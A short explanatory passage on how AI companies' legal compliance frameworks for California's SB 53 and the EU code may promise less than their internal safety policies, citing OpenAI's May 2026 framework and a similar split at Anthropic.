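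A company that faces fines for breaking its own plan has a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, and Not For Private Gain considers this new framework weaker than the company's *Preparedness Framework*. For example, the *Preparedness Framework* applies to models used inside OpenAI, while the new framework mostly covers models released to others. thezvi notes that Anthropic also wrote one document for the law and kept another as its main policy. A regulator could find that both companies had followed their legal plans even if they had ignored the stronger promises that their safety teams rely on.
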